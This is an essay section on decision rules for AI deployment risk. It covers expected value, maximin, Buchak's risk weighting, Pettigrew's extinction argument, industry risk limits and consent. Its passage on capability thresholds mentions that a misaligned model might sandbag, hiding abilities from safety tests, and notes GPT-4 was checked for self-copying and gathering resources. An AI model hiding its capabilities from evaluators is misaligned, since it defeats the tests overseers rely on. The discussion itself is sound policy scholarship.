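Every result so far depends on the argument's last premise, that we should choose the option with the highest expected value. Someone who rejects this premise can accept every probability and loss in the calculation and still reach a different decision.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the world is now worth 90, and that deploying an AI system has a 99% chance of raising that to 100 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0. Deployment has an expected value of 99, so it is the better choice by that rule. Yet people often refuse a 1% chance of disaster. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that is starting to lift. The jump would save the passengers five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing them all. No sane passenger would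 agree, but refusing also has the higher expected value, since five minutes are worth so little. Testing whether people would refuse such a risk even when taking it has the higher expected value requires a case like the first, where the gain is substantial.

### Avoiding the worst case

Under maximin, the simplest rival rule, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Deployment could end at 0 and the status quo stays at 90, so maximin rules out deployment. It would still rule it out if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, because it doesn't use probabilities.

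The political philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for situations in which people cannot put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the bad outcomes of the other options. A precautionary principle treats scientific uncertainty about a serious harm as a reason to guard against it. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes Stephen Gardiner's version, which applies when all of Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

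Gardiner illustrates the principle with a choice between two options. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice. If you knew that A was almost certain to pay, you might prefer A, but Gardiner's principle would no longer apply because you would have a probability to work with.

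People could hardly accept extinction, but it is less clear that nobody can put a probability on it. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, where we can say nothing about the odds, from bounded uncertainty, where we can give a range. He thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, though he also asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10% and 60% for the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years. Milton Friedman and other economists held that people's choices always reveal some probability, much as Carlsmith says that our actions express bets. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but being able to infer a probability from a choice doesn't mean we should trust it.

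Bounds alone can settle some decisions. If the hypothetical one-year delay would cut the risk of extinction by between 0.02 and 0.5 percentage points, it would be worth between $2 trillion and $50 trillion, which exceeds its $1 trillion cost even at the low end. If the range started at 0.001 points, the delay might be worth only $0.1 trillion, so the bounds alone would not show whether it was worth the cost.

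The condition that people care little about the gains is the hardest to meet. It nearly holds for someone who expects AI to bring only wealth, because in one of Jones's models even unlimited wealth raised the average American's welfare by only a sixth, but it fails for anyone who expects AI to cure diseases. Sunstein himself warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would forfeit "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

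Maximin is very expensive to follow unless it is limited to cases where precautions cost almost nothing. Sunstein imagines a poorly informed society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser but still extremely bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for hazards that will almost certainly strike. With the limit, though, the rule adds little to what we already know.

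Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much we would lose by avoiding that worst case. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. Under maximin, a regulator would ban it, but a regulator could reasonably decide to risk losing $10 million for a chance at $2 billion. If the possible loss were human extinction, the same comparison would support strong precautions, unless the ban also gave up something enormous. Sunstein concludes that strong measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he accepts that we may end up taking too many precautions.

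### Delay has a worst case too

Maximin supports delay much less than people tend to assume. In the invented case, waiting a year lowers the chance of extinction only from 1.0% to 0.9%, so extinction is the worst outcome of both options. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it doesn't count this reduction in favour of waiting. Taken strictly, it even favours deploying now, because the worst outcome of waiting is extinction after people have also given up $1 trillion.

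Maximin forbids deployment only if some alternative has no catastrophic outcome, and such an alternative is hard to find. A world without advanced AI could still suffer an engineered pandemic that a well-behaved AI might have prevented. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* makes the general point that trying to be precautionary about everything ends up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all".

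Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic rules out the more fanciful dangers of delay, but not pandemics. Anyone who argues that the danger from AI matters more than the danger from a pandemic has to compare how likely each is and how much a delay would change it. That comparison requires the probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule that uses probabilities but lets people be more cautious than expected value allows. She applies it to climate policy in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, discounted according to the probability of getting at least that much:

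value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The u's are the values of the outcomes, ordered from worst to best, P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as u₂, and so on. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance is weighted by a quarter instead of a half.

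One of her examples is a start-up job that could be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7 to the person who takes it. The person is sure of at least 1 and has an 80% chance of at least 4, a 30% chance of at least 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The expected value is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1, or 4.01. Squaring the probabilities lowers the total to 3.10, so a safer job worth 3.5 would be the better choice.

In the hypothetical choice between 90 for certain and a 99% chance of 100, the formula reduces to r(0.99) × 100. The table also shows the highest risk at which each rule would still allow deployment.

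| Rule (illustrative figures) | Value of deploying at a 1% risk | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 99 | 10% |
| Weighting by p² | 98 | 5.1% |
| Weighting by p^2.5 | 97.5 | 4.1% |
| Weighting by p^10.5 | 90 | 1% |
| Maximin | 0 | None |

The 1% risk becomes unacceptable only with a weighting of about p^10.5, which gives the worse half of the possibilities about 1,400 times as much weight as the better half. Buchak speculates that a reasonable person might give the worse half up to about five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds roughly to p^2.5. She regards maximin as unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

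Reasonable caution changes the answer for some risks. In this example, an estimate of 5%, like Carlsmith's original one, passes on expected value but fails at p^2.5. The result is the same under both rules for the tournament experts' 3%, which passes, and the concerned group's 20%, which fails.

Caution also matters more when the gain from taking the risk is small. In Buchak's climate example, an industrious policy has a 5% chance of an outcome worth −10,000 to future people and otherwise brings 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1% and otherwise brings 0. The industrious policy has the higher expected value, −25 against −100. Weighting by p^2.5 changes the scores to about −764 and −248, which favors precaution. The gain in this example is a twentieth of the possible loss, compared with a ninth in the deployment example, where the chance of disaster is also much lower.

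In the invented example of a one-year delay, weighting by p^2.5 makes the fall in risk from 1.0% to 0.9% count as 0.25 percentage points. This raises the delay's value from $10 trillion to about $25 trillion, and the delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by roughly 0.004 points. Once the deaths that AI might prevent are included, someone this cautious could support the delay if AI would prevent up to about 30% of deaths, compared with 12% under expected value, but not if AI would prevent all of them.

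Kahneman and Tversky's curve for losses inflated the value of the delay by a similar factor, 2.7, and the previous section treated that as a mistake. Sunstein has likewise traced the precautionary principle to people's poor handling of small probabilities. Buchak answers that a person can understand the probabilities perfectly and still choose to give bad outcomes more weight. Her theory doesn't justify every such bias. It implies that a cautious person should give less weight to a small chance of a prize, whereas people who buy lottery tickets give it more. Anyone who uses her weights also has to start with their best estimate of the probability, because raising the estimate to be safe and then weighting it would count the same caution twice.

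A developer's decision to deploy also affects billions of people whose attitudes to risk it doesn't know. For such choices Buchak proposes the Risk Principle, which tells us to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude unless we know that the person affected has a different one. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing them, but not to repair them and arrive late. Under this principle, the p^2.5 row of the table applies, even if most people alive today would happily accept more risk.

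### When caution seems to favour extinction

Risk aversion can also undermine the case for preventing extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, starts from the vast-future version of the argument and replaces expected value with Buchak's rule. Preventing extinction makes a wonderful long future more likely, but also a terrible one, such as billions of people being enslaved by a small group for a billion years.

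He assigns invented values and probabilities to four futures. The last column follows from his formula when the attitude to risk is p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy and shorter | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

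In this example, the happy future is a hundred times likelier than the miserable one, so it dominates the expected value calculation, and reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of very happy life. A risk-averse rule gives more weight to worse outcomes, and under it the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. Reducing the chance of extinction then makes the world worse, and a donor would do better to give to a charity that works to bring about humanity's painless extinction. This result requires only moderate risk aversion, like that of a birdwatcher who prefers seeing 35 new species for certain to an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

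Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to act on this. He expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind the vast-future version, and he leaves open whether they should. The result also depends on his figures. If the chance of the miserable future were one in 100 million, the same birdwatcher would want to prevent extinction. But anyone who wants to count 10¹⁶ future lives and be cautious on their behalf has to say how likely those lives are to be bad.

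Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that people worried about a miserable future can try to prevent the misery itself, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. Trying to hasten extinction might easily make that future more likely. Nobody could arrange a voluntary and painless end, because every person on Earth would have to cooperate. The realistic means are war, environmental ruin or dangerous technology, which might leave survivors in a worse world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention that advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone, so deploying a misaligned system is an especially bad choice for someone who fears a long and miserable future.

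Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question whether we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. Pettigrew describes eight hikers roped together below a dangerous section of a mountain. Their leader can't consult them but knows that five would want to go on and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that the more cautious members of a group deserve extra weight. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the case more naturally. They say this duty also explains why we may give a stranger a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even though the stranger might be averse to risk.

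Our choices also affect which future people will exist and how cautious they will be, which makes it hard to decide according to their attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child who is sure of a satisfactory one. The first child would grow up cautious and the second adventurous. Whichever child the parent has, the other choice would have been better by that child's own attitude to risk, since a cautious person favours the sure outcome and an adventurous person favours the gamble.

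### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Engineers and regulators often instead set a probability of harm that an activity must not exceed, here called a risk limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from two industries. Under American aviation guidance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an aircraft flying continuously would have such a failure about once in 114,000 years. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

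A company using a risk limit estimates the risk before it acts. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. Some rules don't state a number and instead require the company to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, or to use the best available technology. The limit can also vary with the people exposed. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

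A risk limit doesn't require anyone to put a value on human extinction for each decision, and it makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing the results that the risk is acceptable. But it can be far stricter or far looser than expected value. If a regulator borrowed the figure of one in 10,000 as a limit on the total extinction risk from an AI deployment, the risk in the invented case would be 100 times the limit for deploying now and 90 times the limit for deploying after a year's delay.

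If each further year cost another $1 trillion and removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the regulator would require a wait of about 44 years. Under the expected-value rule, the wait would end after about 22 years, when the risk had fallen to 0.1% and another year would remove only 0.01 percentage points. The second 22 years would cost $22 trillion and remove risk valued at $9 trillion. Those years would be even harder to justify if AI would have saved many lives in the meantime. Defending the stricter limit requires a reason beyond expected value, such as extra concern for extinction or for the rights of people who never accepted the risk.

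### Setting a limit for AI

Koessler and colleagues think AI developers should define risk limits but shouldn't yet let them decide whether a model goes out, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They recommend using the limits mainly to work out which abilities in a model should trigger extra safeguards:

1. Choose a limit, such as the largest acceptable rise in the chance that a terrorist obtains a biological weapon.
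2. Map the ways in which a model could contribute to that harm.
3. Work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back under.
4. Test models for those abilities, and require the safeguards when a model has them.

This gives developers something they can measure, though a misaligned model might hide its abilities from the tests. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, among the abilities it was not yet testing for. Häggström reads this as close to an admission that the tests don't work. Ordinary testing also couldn't show that a model met a limit as strict as aviation's, since showing even that the failure rate is below three in a billion would take a billion tests without a failure.

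Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Engineers can give such guarantees for a machine they designed part by part, but training shapes an AI model's internal workings in ways its developers can't fully explain. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into provably safe AI systems. They also sketch a licensing scheme in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance.

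At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define those thresholds by what a model can do instead of by the probability of harm. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did this by rating models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model's highest rating across the four areas determined what the company could do with it. When Koessler and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

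Anthropic rates overall risk in words rather than numbers. In April 2026 it said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, but nobody can compare "low" with a limit of one in 10,000 without first giving it a number. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators very rarely set limits in words alone.

The European Union's AI Act calls for measures against systemic risks that are proportionate to the risks' severity and probability, but it doesn't say what probability would be too high. It does set a precise threshold for computing power. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as posing systemic risk, which brings stricter duties for its developer. Koessler and colleagues consider this kind of threshold useful only as a first filter. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set limits on risk itself, because doing so requires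 deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how to handle the uncertainty in both, and how much safety is worth paying for.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He thinks humanity faces so many other threats that the hope of AI's help justifies that risk. Häggström declines to name his own figure, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰, a risk too small to worry about, and far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy.

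Häggström also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk to 2% over those 35 releases would allow each one only about 0.06%. Releases may not be independent, because they might all share a hidden flaw or all lack it. Surviving the early ones would then be some evidence about the rest. Even so, a limit that each company applies to each of its own models doesn't cap the total risk to the world. A regulator would have to set a total limit and divide it among the developers.

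### Consent

Even a low risk limit would not satisfy someone who thinks AI companies have no right to impose the risk at all. Häggström's taxi driver asks the passengers, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous release would endanger.

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. A report found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test without consulting the public. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The report said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that fully characterising these risks would take further research, but OpenAI released the model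 anyway.

A defender of deployment can reply that nobody could build anything large if every person affected had a veto. Häggström accepts this. He draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that informed consent in the medical sense requires a right to opt out, which large engineering projects can't offer to everyone. Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it, and he sees nothing like that at present.

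Elected governments allow AI companies to operate and could stop them. Societies approve nuclear power stations in a similar way, and Pettigrew thinks a policymaker may build them even if some reasonable citizens find the danger too great. This is probably the best answer a defender has, but it works less well for extinction than for power stations, because most of the people who might die live outside the country where the company is based and have no vote there. Permission by default is also weaker than permission given after a public argument about the risk.

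Delay is also imposed on people, but Buchak's example of a driver who needs no permission to be late suggests that imposing delay is less wrong than imposing risk. A defender of deployment can answer that her example involves only some lost time. An ambulance driver with a dying patient might reasonably set off with broken seat belts, and that is the closer comparison if AI would save tens of millions of lives a year. The comparison supports deployment only to the extent that the cures are real and there is no safer way to get them.

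Companies also say that if they hold back, someone else will build the same system. If that is true, one company's restraint may hardly reduce the risk, and an expected-value rule gives the company little reason to stop. Häggström thinks this explains the companies' behaviour but does not excuse it. Every developer can say the same about the others, and together they create a danger for which each denies responsibility. They could no longer make this argument if an agreement among them or a law bound them all. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would support slowing the race to superintelligence. Polls are weak evidence of what people would accept after hearing about both the danger and the cures, but these give the companies no reason to assume the public consents.
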